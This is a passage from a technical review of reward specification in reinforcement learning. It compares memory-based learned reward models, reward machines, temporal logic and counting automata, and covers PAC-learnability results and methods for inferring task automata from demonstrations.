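The version that predicts totals did so most accurately, but its step rewards, which an agent learns from, were almost as inaccurate as the Markovian network's. In a modified Lunar Lander game, where the craft had to spend 50 steps on the landing pad and then take off and hover, only agents trained with the third version reliably learned to hover.

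Early and colleagues also included the hidden state in the agent's observation. This is again a product process, with a learned vector in place of the machine state. Agents that received the true reward without any such memory did poorly, as expected from the corridor example.

The results are strong evidence that an LSTM can learn this kind of memory under favorable conditions. The labels were exact total rewards from a program rather than human preferences, and the researchers gave the hidden state two dimensions because they knew two were enough. They also swapped some labels at random to imitate human error. On almost every measure, the noise level had to reach at least 0.3 before the third version did as badly as the Markovian network did with clean labels.

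Early and colleagues point out that earlier events may affect a person's later ratings because the task depends on those events, but also through the person's mood or bias. A model with memory can learn both kinds of dependence, and the labels alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### Hidden states and machine states

A reward machine has nearly the same form as these equations. At each step it updates a memory, and the reward depends on that memory and the latest step. The main differences are that the machine's memory can take only a fixed, finite number of values, and that only named events can change it.

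After the coffee event, the machine stays in u₁ until the agent reaches the office, however many steps that takes. An LSTM recomputes its vector at every step, so "has coffee" corresponds to a region of possible vectors, and small changes can add up until the vector leaves that region. Good results on 100-step episodes, such as those in the Key task, therefore do not guarantee that the memory will last through a much longer episode.

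However, a vector can store quantities that vary smoothly. In another of the five tasks, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. One number in the hidden state can track the charge, while an automaton needs a separate state for each level it distinguishes. For many tasks a few states are enough, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) notes that in practice the automaton usually has far fewer states than the environment.

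The hidden state also has no labels. When Early and colleagues plotted the vectors from the Key task, those from before and after the agent picked up the key formed separate groups. They could identify the groups because they had programmed the task and could colour each point by whether the agent had picked up the key. The vectors were also split by the agent's horizontal position, which reflected where it had started and was irrelevant to the reward. With real human judgements, an engineer would not have this information and would have to work out what the groups mean by running test trajectories through the model. A small machine is easier to interpret, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives as one reason to look for the smallest machine that fits the observed rewards.

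Counterfactual updates are also possible with a machine because its list of states is finite, so the agent can go through all of them at every step. An agent cannot go through every possible hidden-state vector. It could replay a step from a sample of them, but it would be relying on a learned update rule in situations where that rule may be wrong.

### Looking back with a transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer instead of carrying a hidden state forward. In a transformer, the network's output for one position in a sequence can draw directly on other positions through a mechanism called attention. In the corridor, the reward for stepping into the office could draw on the earlier step into C.

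The model first uses a transformer to process the states and actions of a clip, with attention at each step restricted to that step and earlier ones, and computes a reward r̂ₜ for each step from the transformer's output. Another attention layer then looks at the whole clip and gives each step a weight wₜ, with the weights adding up to 1. The clip's score is the weighted sum of the rewards, Σ wₜr̂ₜ, which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights let the score depend mainly on a few striking moments, such as a fall, because these may decide a person's judgement.

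The researchers compared clips themselves, between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task, and trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behavior. The first two rows below are scores relative to an expert's, and the last is the percentage of successes:

| Tasks | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
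| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

A one-legged robot also learned to do a double backflip in a single jump from 300 comparisons. An agent with a Markovian reward model failed to learn it, which makes sense because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already flipped.

Two details limit this method on tasks like coffee delivery. During the agent's training, the model computes each reward from only the last H steps, where H is the clip length, so a coffee pickup more than H steps ago cannot affect the reward. The agents in the main experiments also chose actions from the current state alone, which is not enough in the corridor, however good the reward model is.

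### How much of the gain comes from memory?

The maze scores in the table measure whether the robot reaches a goal, which does not depend on history. Kim and colleagues argue that people judged clips by context, such as which way the robot was heading. But their transformer also did well when a program generated the preferences from a Markovian reward, so the need for memory probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. They suggest that access to history produces rewards that are easier to learn from.

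Implementation seems to matter too. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) describes a method with no separate reward network that outperformed the published Preference Transformer results in many environments. The researchers also reimplemented a Markovian reward model with the same data augmentation, and it did about as well as their method. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that a simple feed-forward reward model performed more stably than a transformer, and therefore used it.

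More recent results favor transformers again. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons from 100 crowdsourced annotators. On hopping, walking and running tasks, the Markovian model averaged 60.7, the transformer from *PrefMMT* (2024) 77.4, and the *PrefMoE* model 84.3. In the large maze, the scores were 6.4, 36.8 and 44.8. A Markovian model that filtered out unreliable labels reached only 10.4 there, so noisy labels do not explain most of the gap. The *PrefMoE* model combines four reward heads to represent annotators who disagree, so its further gain over *PrefMMT* has little to do with memory. The Markovian model did slightly better than both transformers at closing a window, a task in which a robot arm goes through much the same motions every time.

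These comparisons change both the type of network and its access to history, so they cannot isolate the effect of memory. The Key task and the double backflip are better evidence because their rewards depend on history by construction.

Many researchers still use models without memory. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls the Markovian network the standard architecture, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds a clip's score from per-step rewards, although people also label the reasons for their choices. *MAPL* (2026) instead trains a transformer on whole trajectories, each reduced to a fixed number of evenly spaced states. This covers the entire episode with little compute, but a brief event such as picking up a cup could fall between two sampled states.

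### Reward models that read the whole transcript

Reward models for language models avoid the order problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three main kinds. Discriminative models add a small output layer to a language model and return a number for a prompt and response. Generative models write a judgement in words, from which engineers extract a score or a choice. Implicit methods use no separate reward model and define the reward through the probabilities the language model assigns to its own outputs.

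A discriminative reward model usually gives each complete response a single score, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares two such scores, so neither response has to be split into independent steps. Suppose an agent has to back up a database before deleting the old copy. Two transcripts may contain the same commands in opposite orders, and a model that reads each transcript from beginning to end can score them differently. The loss on that pair can then fall well below ln 2, its value when the scores are equal. Some models score individual steps of a chain of reasoning, but those scores can also depend on history if the model reads the earlier steps. The Markov restriction matters little here because the "state" is the whole text so far. In practice, the model is limited by how much text it can take in and whether it has learned during training that order matters.

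Robotics researchers have started to build reward models in a similar way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer that takes in images and language. It scores the recording up to each moment and adds up the scores to get a total. People compare two full recordings on criteria they name themselves, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and the model takes the criterion's name as an input. Annotators came up with 41 different labels for the criteria in a task of putting toast on a plate.

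In a simulated task where a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, this method succeeded 84% of the time. Training on a single overall preference succeeded 73% or 79% of the time, depending on how the researchers matched the amount of data. The difference is modest given the margins of error, and the comparison tests the value of named criteria rather than memory. When a robot set a table, however, the rewards for separate criteria rose around the moments when it placed a plate or a cup, while the single-preference reward jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening.

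These names make learned reward models a little more like reward machines, but they describe what people judge, while the names in a reward machine describe the events that change its memory. Generative judges can explain their scores in words, but they write a new explanation for each transcript. Someone has to test such a judge on many transcripts to find out whether it would ever reward an agent for arriving without coffee. With the two-state coffee machine, a person can check this for every possible trace by looking at the diagram, as long as the coffee detector works.

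## Which objectives can each approach express?

Reward machines, temporal logic and learned reward models with memory can all describe the coffee task, so that example shows little about how they differ. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective. For every pair, it establishes whether each formalism can express everything the other can.

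Any objective ranks the policies in an environment from best to worst, possibly with ties. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking that the other can. Subramani and colleagues chose to compare whole rankings, although comparing only the best policies would be simpler. One reason is that training often ends without finding the best policy, so it helps if the objective also ranks the others correctly.

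### Reward machines and temporal logic

In this comparison, a policy's score under temporal logic is the probability that its infinite trace satisfies a formula, and its score under a reward machine is its expected discounted return. Each formalism can express some objectives that the other cannot.

Suppose an agent starts in a safe state. At each step it can stay there or leave for another state, from which it can never return. Let α be the probability that the policy leaves at each step, and let the formula be "never leave". If α is 0, the agent certainly satisfies the formula. If α is even slightly above 0, the agent will leave sooner or later, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. For comparison, the last column below gives the return from a reward machine that pays 1 for each step on which the agent stays, with γ = 0.9:

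| Chance of leaving at each step | Probability of never leaving | Return from the reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula ranks α = 0 highest and all other values equally. No reward machine can express this ranking, because the return from any reward machine changes continuously as α approaches 0. A tiny α hardly affects what happens soon, and because of discounting, what happens much later hardly affects the return. If every policy with α above 0 had the same return, the policy with α = 0 would have that return too, so it could not rank higher.

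This may not count against reward machines. Both columns have the same best policy, and anyone who plans to switch the robot off next week should prefer a 0.1% chance of it leaving at each step to it certainly leaving at once. The formula is satisfied only if the robot never leaves, so it is a poor guide to policies that are merely very safe.

The proof in the other direction needs only one state and three actions, each of which leads back to that state. Three policies each repeat a different action forever, and the objective is to rank them strictly first, second and third. Each policy produces exactly one trace, and a formula is either true or false of that trace, so it cannot put all three policies in strict order. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions produce the ranking, with returns of 10, 0 and −10, and a reward machine with a single state can output these rewards.

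The same problem arises in a more realistic task, such as delivering coffee, if the environment is deterministic. A formula can separate deliveries that meet a deadline from those that miss it, but it can't also rank the punctual ones by speed. When outcomes are random, a formula can rank policies more finely, because they can satisfy it with different probabilities.

### Markovian rewards and whole trajectories

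A reward machine with one state is a Markovian reward, so reward machines can express everything Markovian rewards can, and more. David Abel and colleagues considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they found a task that no Markovian reward captures. Subramani and colleagues later adapted one of the proofs.

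A reward machine can express some objectives that no Markovian reward can. Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and both actions always move it to the other state. A policy is good if it takes different actions in the two states and bad if it takes the same action in both. If a policy chooses a in state 1, switching its action in state 2 from a to b must improve it, so b must have a higher reward than a in state 2. But if the policy chooses b in state 1, the same switch must make it worse, so b must have a lower reward than a in state 2. No Markovian reward can satisfy both conditions. A reward machine can store the previous action and give a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the good policies then have a return of 9 and the bad ones have a return of 0.

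Subramani and colleagues found that five formalisms are mutually incomparable: in any pairing, each can express a ranking that the other can't. Two of the five are reward machines and temporal logic. The others are:

- Limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an infinite run. It can express "never leave", but it ignores anything that happens only once, so it cannot prefer one route to another if both end in the same loop.
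- Regularised objectives, which add a term for how the policy spreads its probability over actions. They can favour committing to either of two equally good actions over tossing a coin between them.
- Nonlinear functions of Markovian return. These can express a threshold, such as reaching a place with probability at least one half, with no extra credit for doing better.

A more general formalism assigns a value to each whole trajectory, and the agent maximises the expected value. It can express every ranking that reward machines, temporal logic or limit-average reward can. It can't express the dislike of coin tosses or the threshold, because a policy that mixes two trajectories always gets a value between theirs.

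Scores on whole trajectories cannot express every ranking of policies, but this may not be much of a loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences over lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a utility function exactly when they satisfy a few axioms of rationality. Subramani and colleagues apply this result to environments with finitely many possible trajectories. If people care only about which trajectories a policy produces and how often, any ranking that such scores cannot express must break one of the axioms. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder whether a more expressive method would offer much benefit.

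A learned reward model that takes a complete episode as input and returns one score can in principle express more than either a reward machine or a formula, at least for episodes short enough to fit in its input. A reward model that takes only the latest step as input is as limited as any other Markovian reward.

### Policies without memory

All of these rankings are over stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. This is an awkward restriction for history-dependent tasks. In the corridor, the best walk needs memory, so it would not appear in the ranking at all. Subramani and colleagues chose the restriction because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce stationary policies. (On the product process, a stationary policy can still use the machine's memory.)

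The negative results also hold for agents with memory. If a formalism cannot produce a particular ranking of the stationary policies, it cannot produce any ranking of a larger set of policies that orders the stationary ones the same way. Reward machines and temporal logic can therefore each still express objectives that the other cannot.

Some of the positive results, however, fail for policies with memory. Among stationary policies, an objective based only on the discounted frequency of each transition can reproduce any reward machine's ranking. This no longer holds when policies can use memory. For example, in a single state with two actions, one policy might choose an action by coin toss at the first step and repeat it forever, while another tosses a coin at every step. Both take each action with probability one half at any given step, so their discounted transition frequencies are identical.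 But a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each change of action gives the first policy nothing and the second an expected 4.5.

In the comparison, the machine or formula also receives every state and action directly. The comparison therefore leaves out the labelling function and the question of whether anyone can detect the events that matter. It also does not measure how hard each kind of objective is to optimise, though Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general.

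### Counting without a limit

A set of finite traces is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in it. Reward machines can express only objectives whose dependence on history is regular in this sense. Temporal logic on finite traces is less expressive. For example, no formula can require an even number of coffee pickups, although an automaton needs just two states to track whether the number is odd or even.

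*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that no finite automaton can express. In a gridworld with letters on some cells, the agent has to visit A some number of times N, then B once, then C exactly N times. N varies from episode to episode and has no upper limit.

No reward machine can reward exactly those histories in which some number of visits to A is followed by B and then the same number of visits to C. Suppose a machine with k states could. There are k + 1 possible counts from 0 to k, so two different counts of visits to A, say i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. If B and then i visits to C follow, the machine must either reward both histories or reward neither, though only the first should be rewarded.

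A counting reward automaton solves the problem by adding counters, which hold non-negative whole numbers. Each transition can check whether a counter is at zero and add to or subtract from it. For the letter task, one counter and two working states are enough. The machine adds 1 for each A, changes state at B, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero. With two counters, such an automaton can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

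The agent pays for this power with a larger state space. The product process must now include the counter values, and these have no upper limit unless someone imposes one. Bester and colleagues impose one by capping the length of an episode. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps and no step adds more than 1, two counters can have around 10,000 combinations of values. A machine with three working states then has around 30,000 configurations, and counterfactual updates could in principle cover every one of them after each step. (They suggest updating only for counter values that have already occurred.)

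If the count is capped, an ordinary reward machine could also express the task by using a separate state for each count, but in practice counters make the description much shorter. In one office task, the agent had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee per recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed three working states regardless of the number of letters, while the reward machine grew with the maximum number and the researchers needed a program to generate it.

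In the letter experiments, one counting automaton covered every value of N and needed fewer samples than existing reward machine methods, which used a separate machine for each N. A comparison with a single reward machine that counted up to the cap would have been fairer.

Unbounded counters also make an objective harder for people to check. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no procedure can determine, for every machine with two such counters, whether it would ever give a reward. A program can determine this for any finite automaton by following its transitions from the start state.

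### Objectives over infinite time

A finite-trace automaton accepts or rejects a trace when the trace ends. Some tasks, such as patrolling two rooms indefinitely, have no natural end. An omega-automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite traces. A common kind, the Büchi automaton, has some states marked as accepting and accepts a trace if it enters those states infinitely often. A Büchi automaton for the patrol can change state when the agent visits room 1, enter an accepting state when the agent next visits room 2, and then start again.

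"Eventually the pendulum stays up forever" is harder, because the automaton can't tell whether the latest upward swing is the last. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton guesses at some point that the pendulum will stay up, and jumps to a second part that it can never leave, where a single fall means rejection. The agent can make this guess itself, as an extra action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains that engineers again train the agent on a product process, but have to design rewards that steer it towards satisfying the formula.

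Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked whether any algorithm could be guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC) for these objectives. For any ε and δ, and in every environment, such an algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps it samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

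Researchers have proved that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Coffee within ten steps" meets this condition, but "eventually coffee" and "never enter the lab" do not, so some very ordinary objectives are not PAC-learnable.

The proof uses pairs of environments that look alike. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state g and its objective is to reach h eventually. In one environment, the first action leads to h with probability p, the second leads to a dead end with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent in g. In the other environment, the two actions swap roles. Until the agent leaves g, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. The chance that it has left g after N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, that is about 0.1% after 1,000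 steps.

The guess matters enormously, because the agent has forever. The right action reaches h with probability 1 and the wrong one never does, however small p is. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples,

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. To extend the result to other formulas, they show that if no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a formula is true, one can label the states of such a pair so that the formula is true exactly when the agent reaches h.

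A discounted reward removes the difficulty because an agent that guesses wrongly loses little. If reaching h gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the right action is worth p / (0.1 + 0.9p), or about 0.01 when p is 0.001. The value is this small because reaching h takes a thousand steps on average, and discounting makes such a late reward worth almost nothing.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalized this idea in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that all trajectories with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable if only the number of samples counts. If computation counts too, an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can calculate its value to any desired accuracy. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

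Reward machines satisfy these conditions because the discounted reward remaining after H steps is at most r_max γᴴ / (1 − γ), where r_max is the size of the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the first 66 steps determine the return to within 0.01. The guarantee is weak, however, because its definition, unlike the 2021 one, doesn't require the number of samples to grow only polynomially, and the general proof treats every possible history of length H as a separate state.

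The theorem also covers an automaton-based substitute for temporal logic, which Bozkurt and colleagues proposed in 2020. It gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ whenever the automaton enters an accepting state, and discounts the future by γ₁ there and by γ₂ elsewhere. For any fixed γ₁ and γ₂ below 1, this objective is PAC-learnable. But its best policy becomes the best policy for the formula only as γ₁ and γ₂ both approach 1, so the guarantee does not extend to the formula itself. Shao criticizes methods of this kind for leaving it unclear how to choose such parameters in practice and for needing too many samples.

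A designer can also set a time limit, or an engineer may know the smallest transition probability in the environment, which gives a lower bound on p. A time limit seems the natural choice for most robots, since a rule that something must never happen usually only has to hold until the end of the shift.

### Matching the form to the objective

A learned reward model faces the same trade-off over infinite time. If its outputs are bounded and the agent discounts them, the resulting objective is uniformly continuous, like a reward machine's. It therefore can't express a literal "never", but an agent can learn to maximise it with a PAC guarantee in a finite environment. That guarantee applies to the model's scores, which may differ from what people wanted.

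A learned reward model is most useful for objectives whose events nobody can list, such as good prose. In principle, an automaton could grade prose too. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different passages of 100 tokens. Because that number is finite, some finite automaton can produce any given scoring of those passages, but nobody could write down the one that grades prose well. A designer might instead use a small automaton with events such as "the argument is clear", but a learned judge would have to detect those events and would therefore do nearly all of the grading. Comparing the formalisms helps little here because the comparison assumes that the events are already defined.

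Reward machines are best suited to objectives that depend on the order of tasks. The events are usually concrete, a few states are enough to track the order, and numerical rewards can favour speed as well as completion. A learned reward model, even one with memory, has to infer from examples that the order matters.

Safety rules usually suit temporal logic or an automaton, provided that a sensor can detect violations. "Never enter the ward without washing your hands first" takes one line to write, and the 2021 theorem is no obstacle over a fixed shift. Combining a rule with other goals is harder. Many people would want safety to come strictly first, with speed only breaking ties. Subramani and colleagues show that some rankings of this kind can't be represented by giving each policy a single number, so neither reward machines nor learned reward models can express them. A large penalty only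 approximates such a ranking. If a delivery adds 1 to the reward and a violation subtracts 1,000, then, ignoring discounting, the agent increases its expected reward by accepting any risk of a violation below 0.1% for one more delivery.

Many real jobs mix these kinds of objective. For example, a care robot should give a patient one pill every eight hours and also be gentle and polite. A general reward machine can express both because each of its states supplies a reward function, which can be learned. The machine would track the pill schedule, and a model trained on human judgements would score the robot's manner.

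## How is an automaton inferred from demonstrations?

Showing a robot a task is often easier than writing a formula for it. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to obtain a temporal logic specification. A person can state it, either directly or in plain language that a program translates. Alternatively, a program can learn it from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

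The usual way to learn an objective from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. A popular remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrator acts randomly but is exponentially more likely to follow trajectories with more reward. It then picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Standard versions add up a reward for each state, so the learned reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state. An engineer who doesn't know which part of the history matters would have to add all of it to the state, and the number of states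 would then grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Scoring a specification

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, kept the maximum-entropy idea but replaced the reward with a specification φ, a yes-or-no test on the whole trajectory. Their method needs two numbers for each candidate specification:

- p, the demonstrator's success rate, which is the probability that a demonstration satisfies φ;
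- q, the probability that an agent satisfies φ by choosing its actions uniformly at random.

The first step is to find the probability of a trajectory, given φ and a success rate p. Many distributions over trajectories have that success rate, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes the least beyond it. This distribution gives trajectory ξ a probability proportional to w(ξ) exp(λφ(ξ)), where w(ξ) is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along ξ, φ(ξ) is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ is set so that the success rate is p.

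φ(ξ) has only two values, so the exponential does too. Successful trajectories therefore have the same probabilities relative to one another as under random behaviour, and so do failures. The probabilities of the successes must now add up to p instead of q, so each success's probability under random behaviour is multiplied by p/q, and each failure's by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

Suppose there are n demonstrations, of which k satisfy φ. The log of their joint probability is

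k ln(p/q) + (n − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

plus a term for random behaviour that is the same for every candidate. Nobody knows p, so the method estimates it as k/n. The expression then becomes n × D(p‖q), where

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q. If all candidates are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability of φ is proportional to exp(n × D(p‖q)). This formula gives a specification and its negation the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out any candidate that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would.

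Here are the scores for five demonstrations:

| Random agent's success rate (q) | Demonstrations that satisfy φ | Score, n × D(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 of 5 | 23.0 |
| 1% | 4 of 5 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 5 of 5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 0 |

A specification that all behaviour satisfies scores zero because it does not help explain the demonstrations. One that random behaviour rarely satisfies scores highly, since five successes would be very unlikely if the demonstrator were not trying to satisfy it. The first candidate in the table is 50⁵, or about 310 million, times as probable as the third. The method also tolerates mistakes. In the second row, a demanding specification that one demonstration violates still scores higher than an easy one that all five satisfy.

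### The candidates do the generalising

A drawback of this formula is that if two specifications accept the same demonstrations, the narrower one always scores at least as well, because it has the lower q.

Suppose the corridor agent makes five moves. It has 32 possible sequences of moves, of which 24 visit the office and 9 deliver coffee. Someone demonstrates five different deliveries. "Visit the office" then scores 5 ln(32/24), or 1.4, and "deliver coffee" scores 5 ln(32/9), or 6.3. But "make one of the five demonstrated sequences" scores 5 ln(32/5), or 9.3. If the set of candidates were unrestricted, the method would always return the candidate that accepts only the demonstrations, which here would reject the other four ways of delivering coffee.

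Whoever draws up the list of candidates therefore has to do the generalising. If the list contains only short formulas about coffee and offices, the narrowest one that fits may well be the intended task. The formula used to choose among the candidates does not favour rules that would make sense to a person.

The same property makes the search faster. Estimating q takes the most computation, because the program must work out how often random behaviour satisfies a formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues order the candidates by implication and search from the narrowest to the broadest. If a candidate accepts no more demonstrations than a narrower one directly before it, it cannot be the best candidate, so the program skips it without computing q.

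### The robot that had to dry off

The method was tested on a gridworld with coloured tiles: red for lava, yellow for recharging, blue for water and brown for drying. In the full task, the robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one, and if it steps on blue, it must step on brown before going to yellow. The last rule depends on history, so an automaton for it has to record whether the robot is wet and whether it has ever recharged while wet.

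The robot started with a handwritten formula for recharging and avoiding lava, but lacked the rule about drying off. A human operator gave it five demonstrations. The researchers used a small grammar to generate possible extra rules from the four colours and operators such as "always", "once" and "since", then joined each rule to the known formula. After they removed those that could never be true, 930 candidates remained. One rival to the drying rule was that the robot should be wet before entering lava.

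The search took about 95 seconds and computed q for 172 candidates, or about 18% of the list. It returned exactly the missing requirement, which is that after being on blue, the robot must visit brown before it goes to yellow.

The result is impressive for five demonstrations, but it comes from one small map. The researchers knew the answer when they chose the grammar, and the robot's colour sensor had no errors. The 95 seconds also seem to exclude the time needed to work out which candidates imply which others. The researchers say this step can be slow, though its results can be reused on other maps with the same events.

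### A learned reward that leads into lava

The same paper gives a contrasting example of a learned reward. The researchers removed the water and drying tiles, leaving the task of recharging while avoiding lava, and applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The reward could depend on whether a tile was red, whether it was yellow and whether the robot was wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent optimising the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When the researchers then removed the charging tile in the top left corner and kept the same reward and discount factor, the agent's best path went through lava, although it could have reached another charger safely.

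The cause is a trade-off between danger and delay. At γ = 0.69, a reward three steps away is discounted to about a third of its value, and one eight steps away to about a twentieth. If the path to the remaining charger is short through the lava but long around it, the penalty for lava may be smaller than the reward lost to discounting on the detour. A specification rules out this trade-off because any trajectory that touches lava fails.

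This example is a fair warning about adding up rewards, but it is a single illustration, and the researchers acknowledge that another discount factor could have avoided the failure. Once the water is gone, an ordinary reward on tiles can express the task, so the failure came from the wrong balance of numbers, not from a lack of memory. The example is therefore evidence against one learned Markovian reward, but not against the history-dependent models of Early and colleagues or Kim and colleagues, which the researchers did not test.

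### Joining specifications with "and"

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues were mainly interested in combining tasks. If specifications φ_A and φ_B each have the value 0 or 1, "A and B" has the smaller of the two values and "A or B" has the larger. With automata, "and" means running both on the same events and accepting only when both accept. If they have m and n states, the combined automaton needs at most m × n states.

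Adding rewards is less reliable than joining the tasks with "and". Suppose one plan completes both tasks 40% of the time and neither the rest of the time, while another completes the first task 90% of the time and never the second. If each completed task earns a reward of 1, the expected totals are 0.8 and 0.9, so the agent abandons the second task. If the tasks are joined with "and", the plans succeed with probability 0.4 and 0, so the agent attempts both tasks. Different reward weights would fix this case, but someone would have to find them and might need to change them in the next environment.

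Two specifications may conflict, so that no trajectory satisfies both, and a mistake in either one carries over to their combination. In the gridworld, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues confirmed that the robot could satisfy the old and new rules together. But the experiment didn't fully test their proposal to learn subtasks separately and combine them later, because one of the two parts was handwritten and already included in every candidate.

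### Learning from a failed attempt

The original formula takes into account only whether each demonstration succeeded. This ignores useful information when the environment is partly random, because a person can often recognise the goal of an attempt that failed through bad luck. The formula also models the demonstrator as over-optimistic, because it raises the probability of every successful trajectory, including those that succeed through a lucky slip, as though the demonstrator could anticipate the slip.

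Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fixed this with maximum causal entropy, which allows each action to depend only on what has already happened. They compute values backwards from the end of the episode, where success has value θ and failure has value 0. The value Q of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, and the value of a decision is V = ln Σ exp(Q), summed over the available actions. The demonstrator takes each action with probability exp(Q − V). The number θ measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well, and a binary search adjusts it until the predicted success rate matches the observed one.

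Suppose one move remains and θ is 5. Going right completes the task unless the agent slips, which happens one time in 32, and going left never completes it. Q is 4.84 for right and 0 for left, so the model gives the demonstrator a 99% probability of going right. If the demonstrator goes right and slips, the failed attempt is still about twice as likely under this specification as under random actions. The original formula would multiply its likelihood by about 0.08, given the same success rates of 96% for the demonstrator and 48% for a random agent.

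The new calculation needs a tree of every possible sequence of moves and outcomes. With four moves and two outcomes per move, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, sequences of ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree into a binary decision diagram, which merges identical branches and skips choices that make no difference. They prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the episode. In their gridworld, the diagrams for the non-trivial specifications had between 523 and 1,913 nodes and took about one to two seconds to build.

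They tested the model on six demonstrations of the recharging task with a limit of ten steps. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time, and nobody labelled it as a failure. The scores below are log-likelihoods relative to random actions:

| Specification | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
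| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The true task made the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely as the second-best candidate did. Another test used only a single failed demonstration. Under the causal model, the true task was more than three times as likely as any alternative, while the original model ranked it last, below random behaviour.

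In these tests, the researchers compared a handful of specifications they had picked. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find good candidates, and they consider sensible prior probabilities essential to prevent overfitting.

### Searching without a list

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, removed the list. Their method can propose any finite automaton over the given events, and it looks for one that minimises

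size of the automaton + θ × surprise of the demonstrations.

θ is a weight, set to 1. Size is the number of bits needed to write the automaton. Surprise is −ln of the probability that the causal-entropy model assigns to the demonstrations if the demonstrator is pursuing that automaton's task. The size term partly replaces the earlier hand-made list, since an automaton that memorises several long demonstrations usually takes more bits than one that expresses a rule they share.

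There are infinitely many automata, and an automaton can't be adjusted gradually in the way that a neural network's weights can. The method gets around this by inventing labelled examples. It repeats three steps:

1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with all the examples so far. At first there are none.
2. Find a point where the demonstrator's behaviour is surprising under this automaton, and generate a different way the episode could have continued from there.
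3. Reverse the automaton's verdict on that alternative, and add it to the examples with its new label.

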